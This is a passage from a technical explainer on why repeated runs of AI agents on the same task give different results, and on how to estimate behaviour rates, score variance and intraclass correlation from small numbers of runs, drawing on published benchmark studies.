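# Variance between runs in agent evaluations, and why a run of a few transitions cannot establish a rate of behaviour

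## What a run records and what a claim about behaviour asserts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as those for searching files, running commands, querying databases or sending emails. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request for a tool, a surrounding program (the harness) carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or text. An evaluation tests the harness and the model together, so "the agent" here means both, as in the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

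An agent given the same task twice often takes two different paths, and sometimes it succeeds on one and fails on the other. This makes an agent's behaviour harder to describe than it looks. A log might show an agent issuing the same broken command three times in a row. Whether that log supports the claim that the agent repeats its mistakes depends partly on how much evidence the log contains and partly on what the claim means.

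### From a log to a count

A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt until the attempt ends. Anthropic calls this a trial, and other writers call it a sample or trajectory. Its log, or transcript, typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their outputs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The institute's early case study covered 6,390 transcripts from hacking exercises, many of them as long as a novel.

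*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as a series of steps. At step *k*, the model receives a context *C<sub>k</sub>*, which contains every earlier message, and generates a response *G<sub>k</sub>*. The environment then returns *R<sub>k</sub>*, such as the output of a command. The run is the sequence *C*<sub>1</sub>, *G*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>, *G*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on to the last step. Each response therefore depends on everything before it in that run.

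To count behaviour in a run, the analyst first reduces each message to a label. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, do this with a rule that labels any message carrying a tool call with the name of the tool. A short log might then read user, search, edit, search, execute. This log has four *transitions*, which are moves from one step or state of a run to the next. Cho and colleagues treat both searches as one state, whatever came before them, and count what follows. An edit follows one search and an execution follows the other, so each gets an estimated probability of one half. They then correct the estimates so that unseen follow-ups do not get a probability of zero.

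Merging states in this way discards history, so a search after twenty failures counts the same as the first search of the run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a similar model of states and transition probabilities to agent logs and tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. If the previous state does help, a single table of transition counts is too crude a summary.

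Most transitions are irrelevant to any particular behaviour. An *opportunity* is a transition at which the behaviour could occur, and an *event* is an opportunity at which it did. The example from here on is an agent immediately repeating a failed tool call. Each transition out of a failed tool call is an opportunity, and it is an event if the agent's next action calls the same tool with the same arguments.

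Even this simple behaviour needs some rules for counting. If the agent gives up after a failure and writes its final answer, that is an opportunity without an event. If the agent repeats the call and it fails again, the second failure is a new opportunity. If a time limit ends the run right after a failure, that failure is left out of the count because the agent's response to it was never observed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* likewise counts only the transitions observed before a run was interrupted.

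A rate of reaction to failed tool calls also depends on what counts as "failed". *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool call as failed if it returns no valid result. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) deliberately breaks tools, with faults that include explicit error messages, silent hangs and answers that look fine but are wrong. An agent can hardly react to a wrong answer unless it notices the error, so a count that includes such answers measures detection as well as reaction. The paper also separates permanent faults, which recur on every call until somebody fixes the cause, from transient ones, which clear up by themselves. Repeating a call is pointless if the fault is permanent but sensible if it is transient, so a high rate of repetition does not by itself show that the agent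 is behaving badly. A transcript may also omit a tool failure, a case raised by *Transect* (2026), a tool for reading long agent transcripts. A count based on that transcript would leave the failure out of the denominator, and nothing in the transcript would show the omission.

The denominator needs the most care. *EmailBench* (2026) reports how many failed runs contain two adjacent calls to the same tool with different arguments. It labels this figure a repetition measure, not an error-recovery rate. The denominator is failed runs, not failed calls, and two such calls do not establish that any error occurred. A failed call is also different from a failed run. Agents recover from many errors, so *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses "error" for a problem at one step and "failure" for the final outcome.

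Some runs give the agent no opportunity to show the behaviour being measured. In 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues made with faults switched on, the agent never encountered an injected fault, in some cases because it made no tool call. The agent's rate of reacting to injected faults in such a run is undefined, not zero.

### Six runs of one task

Suppose an evaluator gives one agent one task six times under the same settings and counts as above. The figures are invented.

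| Run | Failed calls (opportunities) | Repeated at once (events) | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| D | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| E | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| F | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The *run rate* is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities within one run. The last column shows that the agent repeated every failed call in run D and none in run B. Something may have made the agent more likely to repeat failed calls in D, but two failed calls may be too few to show this, or to support the claim that it always repeats them in D and never does in B.

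### Three things the sentence could mean

The statement "In run D the agent repeated both of its failed calls" describes what happened in one run. If the analyst has set a counting rule and applied it correctly, the statement has no margin of error, because it concerns two calls and the log contains both.

The claim "This agent repeats failed calls on this task" refers to an *underlying rate*, which is the probability that the agent shows the behaviour at an opportunity, over all the runs it could have produced under fixed conditions. No log contains this rate, and the six runs are a sample of those possible runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction for success and failure. A given agent has one fixed, generally unknown, probability of success on a given task. The outcome varies randomly between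 attempts, but the probability stays the same.

"This agent repeats failed calls", with no task named, is a claim about a population of tasks, and whether it is true depends on which tasks are included and in what proportions. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If three quarters of the work is the hard task, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. With the proportions swapped, the same agent succeeds 65% of the time. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. More runs of the same tasks can make the estimate of the first as precise as one likes, but they do not reduce the uncertainty about tasks that nobody has tried. All six runs in the example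 share one task, so they provide almost no evidence about other tasks, however long run F continues.

A *per-run claim* ascribes a tendency to the agent, or to one run compared with another, based on a run rate. An example is "In run D the agent always repeats". This reads as a description of the run, and it is true if it only means "two out of two". But "always" also suggests that the agent would repeat after a third failed call in run D, which is a claim about a probability. Comparing D with B adds the claim that the probability of repeating was higher in D than in B, so that the two runs were not draws from the same underlying rate. People drop the words "in run D" when they summarise, which turns the statement into a claim about tasks in general.

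### Why the same settings give different runs

Runs with the same settings differ mostly because language models generate text by random sampling. For each next token (a word or part of a word), the model produces a set of probabilities, and the software draws one token according to them. That token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so one different word early on can change the rest of the run.

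A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory should make every run the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Rounding caused the differences. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on other customers' activity. When the researchers kept the order the same whatever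 the load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

An agent's environment can also change between runs, as when websites change or servers slow down. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), some models began one statistics task by installing a large set of software packages, and under a tight memory limit the machine ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Anthropic's engineers also noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic. Fixing a random seed removes only some of the variation. Iannillo and colleagues seeded their fault injector, but which fault it injects also depends on the calls the agent has already made, so if those calls differ between runs, the faults may differ too.

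An underlying rate is defined "under fixed conditions", so an evaluator has to state what was fixed, including the model, the harness, the prompt, the memory limit and the tools. Changing the memory limit, for example, may change the rate. Some outcomes should not count towards any rate for the agent, so *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) checks each run for problems such as failed logins on the server before scoring it.

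### Putting a size on the uncertainty

*Variance* measures how widely a set of results scatters. It is the average squared distance from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For a yes-or-no result with probability *p* of yes, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

The *standard error* is how far an average over *n* results would typically fall from the true value if someone repeated the whole experiment. For independent results, it equals the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so halving it takes four times as many results. A *95% confidence interval* is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. With plenty of data, it extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If an agent passes 75 of 100 independent runs, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3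 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 66% to 84%.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, put each agent through the same 100 simulated phone calls three times and computed a completion rate each time. Its error bars show one standard error. Readers often take any error bar for a 95% confidence interval, but the paper includes an explicit note that these are not. Under the usual assumption that such rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval based on only three rates would be more than four times as long.

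Evaluators mostly report success on whole tasks as one of three probabilities. *pass@1* is the probability that one attempt succeeds, *pass@k* the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* the probability that all *k* succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a pass@1 of 75%. Over three independent attempts, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts can rely on the pass@3 figure, but pass^3 is the relevant one for a customer who needs the agent to work every time.

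The 75% in these figures is assumed to be known, but in practice it is estimated from a handful of runs. The standard method, which Bjarnason and colleagues also use, is to look at every way of picking *k* of the recorded attempts. Suppose the agent succeeded in three attempts out of four. There are four ways to pick three of the four attempts, and each includes a success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Only one includes no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%, well below 42%. The method is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but with four attempts any single estimate can be far off.

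## Repeating the task: how far scores move between identical runs

Most published agent scores come from a single attempt at each task. To see how much such a score depends on luck, someone has to repeat the whole benchmark with the same model, harness and settings. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the benchmark ten times for each of twelve configurations. Each pass through the benchmark, called a *sweep* here, runs every task once and gives one score.

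### Ten sweeps of one benchmark

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from software projects on GitHub. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has resolved the issue. Twelve configurations each attempted all 500 issues ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

The configurations combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote one of the harnesses, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have been trained on it. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it with the other, R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview ran on local machines and Devstral-2 ran on its maker's servers, so a bug in one set-up is unlikely to explain a pattern found in all of them.

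The table gives the mean of the ten scores and their standard deviation, in per cent.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
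| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and the worst of ten sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature, and a team that ran it once could have reported either number. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single sweeps by the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Many papers report improvements of that size based on one sweep per agent.

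The standard deviation was no smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and it was larger in four. Ten sweeps estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance, but the scores clearly still varied. DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one harness and 15 points lower in the other. Setting the temperature to 0 may therefore worsen an agent's performance without making its score repeatable.

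The score for a full benchmark run doesn't show how often individual tasks switch between passing and failing. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at the recommended temperature, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 shows that 37.4% of tasks passed on some of the five attempts but not all. Devstral-2 in nano-agent did better, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but its results still varied between attempts on 27% of tasks. The paper's introduction mentions gaps of up to 24.9 points between best-case and worst-case performance, but that figure is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass^5 and pass@5 is larger.

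### From the spread of a score to the noise in one task

The standard deviation of 1.5 points is for an average over 500 tasks, and results on a single task vary more between runs. We can estimate that single-task variation from the 1.5-point figure.

If an agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the variance of one run of that task is *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The *within-task variance* is the average of this quantity over all tasks. A score is the mean of 500 outcomes, so if the outcomes in a sweep vary independently, the variance of the score is the within-task variance divided by 500. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the variance of the score is 0.015², or 0.000225. Multiplying by 500 gives a within-task variance of 0.1125.

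A single run of a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 0.344, so the total variance of single outcomes is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.2257. Part of this variance comes from the tasks, because some are easier for the agent than others, and the rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. The variance from runs is 0.1125, so on this calculation run noise accounts for about half of the total.

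If the agent either always solved or never solved each task, every sweep would give the same score and the standard deviation would be zero. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, all the variation would be run noise, but averaging over 500 tasks would still keep the standard deviation down to 2.1 points. These limits make the result of 1.5 points more plausible, and they show that it is in the upper part of the possible range.

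An estimate from ten scores is rough, however. Applied to all twelve configurations, the same calculation gives shares of run noise from 18% to 93%, and much of that scatter must be error in the standard deviations. The pass@5 and pass^5 figures offer a better check because they are based on all 5,000 individual outcomes of a configuration. The within-task variance is *q* = *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that five attempts at a task disagree is 5*q* − 5*q*². Since *q* never exceeds one quarter, this chance lies between 3.75*q* and 5*q*. DeepSWE-preview's attempts disagreed on 37.4% of tasks, so its average within-task variance is between 0.075 and 0.100, which is 33% to 44% of the total. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the check gives 23% to 31%, consistent with the 26% estimated from the spread of its scores. "About half" is therefore a little high for DeepSWE-preview, and two fifths is safer.

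### When runs share a cause

All of this assumes that the outcomes in a sweep do not rise and fall together. If the server is slow during one sweep, for example, many tasks may suffer at once. The variance of such a shared shift adds to the variance of the score, and it does not shrink as the benchmark adds tasks. Anyone who estimates the noise within tasks from the score will mistake the shift for part of that noise. For DeepSWE-preview, either chance or a shared shift with a standard deviation of half a point would be enough to explain why the first estimate came out above 0.100.

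In a study of infrastructure noise, Anthropic's engineers tested how far one shared condition, the limit on computing resources, can move a score. They ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same Claude model and harness. The strictest setting killed a run as soon as it exceeded the resources specified for the task, and the loosest had no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points.

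Most of the rise came from agents using the extra memory to install large software packages or run heavy test suites, and so solve tasks that had been out of reach. When the engineers raised the limit to three times the specification, errors dropped to 2.1% but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

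The engineers changed these settings on purpose, so the 6-point difference does not measure how much a score drifts when everyone tries to keep conditions fixed. It does show why repeated runs can agree with one another and still mislead. Ten runs of the benchmark on one cluster in one afternoon all share that cluster's memory limit and that afternoon's traffic, so their standard deviation does not capture how much either affects the score. Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several days and times of day, and advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched.

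### The intraclass correlation

The split between tasks and runs has a standard name in statistics. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, and here the groups are tasks:

intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The intraclass correlation is therefore one minus the share of run noise. For pass-or-fail outcomes, it is also the difference, averaged over the tasks, between the chance that a second run succeeds when the first succeeded and the chance that it succeeds when the first failed. A value of 1 means that the second run always has the same outcome as the first, while 0 means that the first outcome does not help predict the second beyond the agent's overall success rate.

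*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) borrows this measure from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to judge whether a test gives the same person the same result twice. The team ran agents 64 times on each of 215 questions from two benchmarks. They used all 165 validation questions from GAIA, which need reasoning and tools and have three levels of difficulty. They drew the other 50 at random from the 824 questions in FRAMES, whose answers require several documents. Another model graded the answers, so any inconsistency in its grading also counts as run noise. The team expected this effect to be small but did not measure it.

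The table below shows GAIA results for two models with web search. The last column is calculated from the published variances. The probability that two runs of a task disagree is twice the within-task variance.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
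| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

On FRAMES, the values ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search, although GPT-5 was the more accurate of the two.

Mustahsan and colleagues take the 0.304 to mean that GPT-4o's single-run results on Level 3 are essentially unreliable, and GPT-5's 0.629 to mean that it is more consistent there. But the last column shows that GPT-4o's results change less between runs. It fails Level 3 questions so regularly that two of its runs agree 91% of the time, while two runs of GPT-5 disagree about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's correlation is low because the questions hardly differ for it. It has almost no chance of success on nearly all of them, so even a little run noise makes up most of the variation. The paper's guide to interpretation allows for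 this case and recommends publishing the within-task variance next to the correlation. Without that variance, readers can't tell whether a low correlation comes from an erratic agent or from a set of tasks that are all equally hard for it.

The team estimated the between-task variance from the tasks' raw success rates, which inflates it when there are few runs per task. A success rate over a few runs is partly luck, so raw rates differ even between tasks that are equally hard. With *T* runs per task, the variance of the raw rates includes the true between-task variance plus the within-task variance divided by *T*. The second term is negligible at 64 runs, but at two runs it is half the within-task variance, and the correlation comes out too high.

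In the paper, the estimated correlation for GPT-4o on Level 3 fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the decline to regression to the mean, but leftover run noise would produce nearly the same numbers, 0.48 at two runs and 0.35 at eight. Subtracting the within-task variance divided by *T* before computing the correlation corrects for this noise. An evaluator with three or five runs per task should always do this, or the agent will look more consistent than it is.

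### Stronger agents on longer tasks

The models in these two studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and better agents sometimes vary less between runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 recorded failures of online services and asked which component had caused each one. In three sweeps on GPT-6 Luna, the coding agent Codex identified the right component in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases. In three sweeps on the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, its scores ranged only from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of one case.

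They also measured the share of cases that an agent solved in some of the three sweeps but not all. For Codex and a second agent that queries the data with SQL, this share was 32% to 36% on Luna and 7% to 8% on Sol. If an agent solves a case with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that three attempts disagree is 3*p*(1 − *p*). The within-task variance is *p*(1 − *p*), a third of that, which gives about 0.11 for Luna and 0.025 for Sol. Run noise makes up roughly half of all variation on Luna and a fifth on Sol. Because this proportion is also lower on Sol, a score near the ceiling doesn't fully explain Sol's steadiness.

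Luna's sweeps also differ more than these numbers would suggest. With 90 cases and a within-task variance of 0.11 to 0.12, scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points if outcomes were independent. The actual scores of 62, 69 and 76 have a standard deviation of 7 points. Three sweeps are too few to tell whether chance or a shared cause explains the difference, but anyone who compared two methods using one Luna sweep each could have ranked them in the wrong order.

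A stronger agent does not necessarily score more consistently on long professional tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times with each of five agents, excluding runs that failed for infrastructure reasons. The benchmark's tasks imitate extended work in eleven professional fields, and its scores are grouped into pass, partial and fail bands. The share of tasks whose repeated runs fell in more than one band was 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the newer Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 38%, higher than for its predecessor.

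On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, between 27% and 42% of 66 tasks switched between pass and fail within five runs, depending on the agent. Here Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the comparison, had a recorded pass on 43 tasks, and 21 of those also had at least one failure in five runs. The runs came from public leaderboard submissions with different harnesses, so the figures reflect the harness as well as the model.

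Such shares depend on the number of repeats. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task will fail at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. "Unstable in five runs" can therefore describe an agent that succeeds half the time or one that succeeds 90% of the time, and with fifty runs almost every task that is neither certain nor impossible would count as unstable. The intraclass correlation does not depend on the number of repeats in this way. For Sonnet 4.6 on a larger set of 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040, which gives a correlation of 0.78. The noise varied widely between tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across repeats, while the tasks that changed band had one of 0.350. Of the 24 tasks that Sonnet passed at least once, it passed 12 every time.

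The share of results that changed band also differed between two campaigns with the same configuration. In the first, 25% of Sonnet's results on the 87 tasks changed band. The team then ran 50 of those tasks afresh, and 46% did. At the earlier rate, about 13 of the 50 would have changed band, but 23 did. The gap is hard to attribute to chance, and the paper does not settle on an explanation. Something that the configuration file did not record may have differed between the two campaigns.

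Two runs of the same task can earn very different partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents operate real business software through a web browser and gave points for each part of the work that passed a check at the end. On a staff grievance task that involved several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 of the available points in three runs. In the best run it completed the personnel records, the expenses and the follow-up tasks. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

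Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same starting state before each run and conclude that the environment cannot have caused the differences. Restoring the state rules out leftovers from earlier runs, but not slow pages or busy model servers of the kind that Anthropic's engineers encountered. Shi and colleagues also picked the two tasks as illustrations, so the tasks can't show how large the spread typically is. They do show that one agent can nearly succeed at a task in one run and fail completely in another, so a reader with only one of the logs would describe the agent differently depending on which log they had.

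### Why recorded successes look worse the second time

Sediqin and colleagues found that, among tasks that changed band, repeats averaged 0.12 to 0.31 below the recorded score when it was a pass, depending on the agent, and 0.27 to 0.67 above it when it was a failure. The mean change across all tasks was close to zero.

The lower success rate when agents repeat tasks they had passed is *regression to the mean*, and does not show that the agents got worse. Results selected for being high contain more than their share of good luck, which does not carry over to the next attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% of the time on the other half, for an overall rate of 60%. Three quarters of its successes will come from the easy half. If the evaluator repeats only the tasks with a recorded success, the expected rate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%, which is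 25 points below the recorded 100%. If the evaluator repeats only the failures, the expected rate rises from 0% to 37.5%. The agent has not changed, and its expected rate on a repeat of all tasks is still 60%.

The size of the fall depends on the intraclass correlation. In the example it is 0.375, the difference between 75% and 37.5%. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the correlation is about 0.6, so a task solved in one sweep has roughly a three-in-four chance of being solved in the next. If a team uses successful logs to show which tasks the agent can do, it can expect the agent to fail about a quarter of those tasks on a second try.

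Sediqin and colleagues' figures exaggerate the effect, as they acknowledge in their appendix, because the averages include only tasks whose repeats fell into more than one band. If such a task has a pass on record, at least one repeat must have scored below a pass, so the selection almost entirely determines the direction of the change. Only tasks with a partial score on record could move in either direction, and their averages fell for four agents and stayed flat for the fifth. Measuring regression properly would require repeating every recorded pass and averaging over all of them, including those whose repeats all passed.

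### Stable averages, unstable tasks

A standard deviation of 1 or 2 points between identical runs is modest, and most benchmark averages, the figures people compare, come back nearly the same. We should expect this even if single tasks are noisy, because unlucky failures and lucky successes mostly cancel in an average over many tasks.

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran GPT-5.4-mini three times on 187 web-shopping tasks. Its success rate averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points between runs. Yet it solved 46.5% of the tasks at least once and 27.8% all three times, so the outcome differed between runs on nearly one task in five. This implies a within-task variance of 0.062 and, over 187 independent tasks, a standard deviation of about 1.8 points in the average. The observed 0.9 is, if anything,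 low, but three runs can easily produce a figure that low by chance.

The same agent's average varied more on 106 tasks from a discussion site, where its success rate of 34.6% had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across three sweeps. Independent runs at that success rate would have a standard deviation of at most 4.6 points, and only if every task had the same chance of success. Three sweeps again give only a rough estimate of the spread, but chance differences cancel less when a benchmark has fewer tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues found that a plain agent could beat an agent with added memory in one sweep and lose to it in another, when both had the same number of steps.

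How steady a headline score looks also depends on what goes into it. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) scored coding assistants on 32 test points, made up of 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and an ill-tempered simulated user. Over five runs, one agent based on the model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.28 out of 100 on the overall quality index, with a standard deviation of 0.94, and the paper describes the benchmark as stable on that basis. Results looked less stable on formal checks, such as whether the project's tests pass. The agent passed 15 of the 32 points in all five runs, failed one in all five, and passed the other 16 in some runs but failed them in others.

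The paper gives enough detail to compute the intraclass correlation. Three points passed once, five twice, four three times and four four times. From these counts, the within-task variance is 0.128 and the variance of the raw pass rates is 0.100, which gives an uncorrected correlation of 0.44. Subtracting a fifth of the within-task variance from the variance of the pass rates lowers the correlation to 0.37, so more than 60% of the variation in single outcomes is run noise. With 32 independent points, the formal pass rate should then have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Most of this noise doesn't show in the index because the formal checks are only one of six equally weighted components. The other five are grades from a model that reads the whole log and can give credit for partly finished work.

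A stable average therefore supports a claim about the average on those tasks under those conditions, to within a few points. It does not justify concluding that the agent can do a particular task because it did it once, or that it has lost an ability because it failed to repeat a recorded success. The six invented runs with failed calls are all of a single task, so luck cannot average out across tasks.

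## Comparing the logs: how far behaviour differs between identical runs

Two runs can both pass a task and still differ in which tools the agent used, in what order and at what cost. Describing an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing how much of it repeats. Two or three logs will show a feature that hardly varies between runs, but if it varies widely, the next three may look quite different.

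### How one word can change a run

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared their runs token by token and recorded where two logs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the recommended temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. In both cases the runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, and temperature 0 delayed this by only a sentence or two.

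A small difference between two runs can grow as an agent works in a loop. One different token can change the rest of a sentence, which can lead to a different tool call. The environment then returns different results, so the two contexts differ by pages of output, and every later choice depends on that output.

Bjarnason and colleagues illustrate this with a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to change Paginator, which splits long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched one file, whose location it had correctly assumed, but inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. In the second, it searched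 the whole directory, studied the surrounding code more closely, found the right place and passed.

The case shows how a small difference can lead to opposite outcomes, but not that token 94 decided them. The runs could have diverged again at any later token, so the first might still have recovered and the second might have failed. To measure the effect of the wording, someone would have to restart the agent many times from token 94 with each version and compare the success rates.

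Most early differences probably have little effect on the outcome. Devstral-2's runs also diverge early, yet on most tasks all five of its attempts in nano-agent had the same outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues expect differences to compound in longer runs, though they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

### Where two answers part

The first differing token is the earliest point at which behaviour could differ. To find where it does differ, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent in commercial use that answers questions about software products. The agent chooses what to look up in the documentation and how many searches to send at once. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings.

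Each question came with one documentation page that answers it, and a run counted as a hit if the agent retrieved that page. The hit rate over all runs was 61.5%. The agent found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions and in all ten for 50.9%, so for 18.5% of questions it found the page in some runs but not others. On those questions it succeeded in about 57% of runs, so whether a single run found the page was close to chance. A hit does not guarantee a correct answer, and an agent can also answer correctly from another page.

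Gupta and colleagues then compared the answers from each pair of runs on the same question. Ten runs make 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs in total. A language model judged that the two answers differed in 8,092 of these pairs, about a quarter. For each pair that differed, the team lined up the two logs and looked for the first step at which the agent had acted differently.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
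|---|---|
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| *of which: number of searches in the first round* | *20.1%* |
| Final text only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

For example, on a question about reports for administrators, the agent began with four searches in one run and three in another. The answers could conflict even when the searches matched. In 185 pairs, the answers contradicted each other on a fact, such as whether a customer can reset a certain kind of test environment.

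The shares depend on how the team detected differences. One search more or fewer always counted, but different wording counted as a clear split only if the searches' similarity fell below 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 10 percentage points of the 43.9% come from pairs with no clear split, only small differences in wording that added up. Gupta and colleagues did not try other thresholds.

The table also can't show that differences in the number of first searches cause answers to differ, because the team set aside all pairs with equivalent answers. If the number differs just as often in those pairs, it doesn't explain why answers differ. A direct test would be to fix the number of searches and see whether the answers agree more often. Gupta and colleagues suggest changes of this kind but have not tried them.

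### Measuring mix, order and effort

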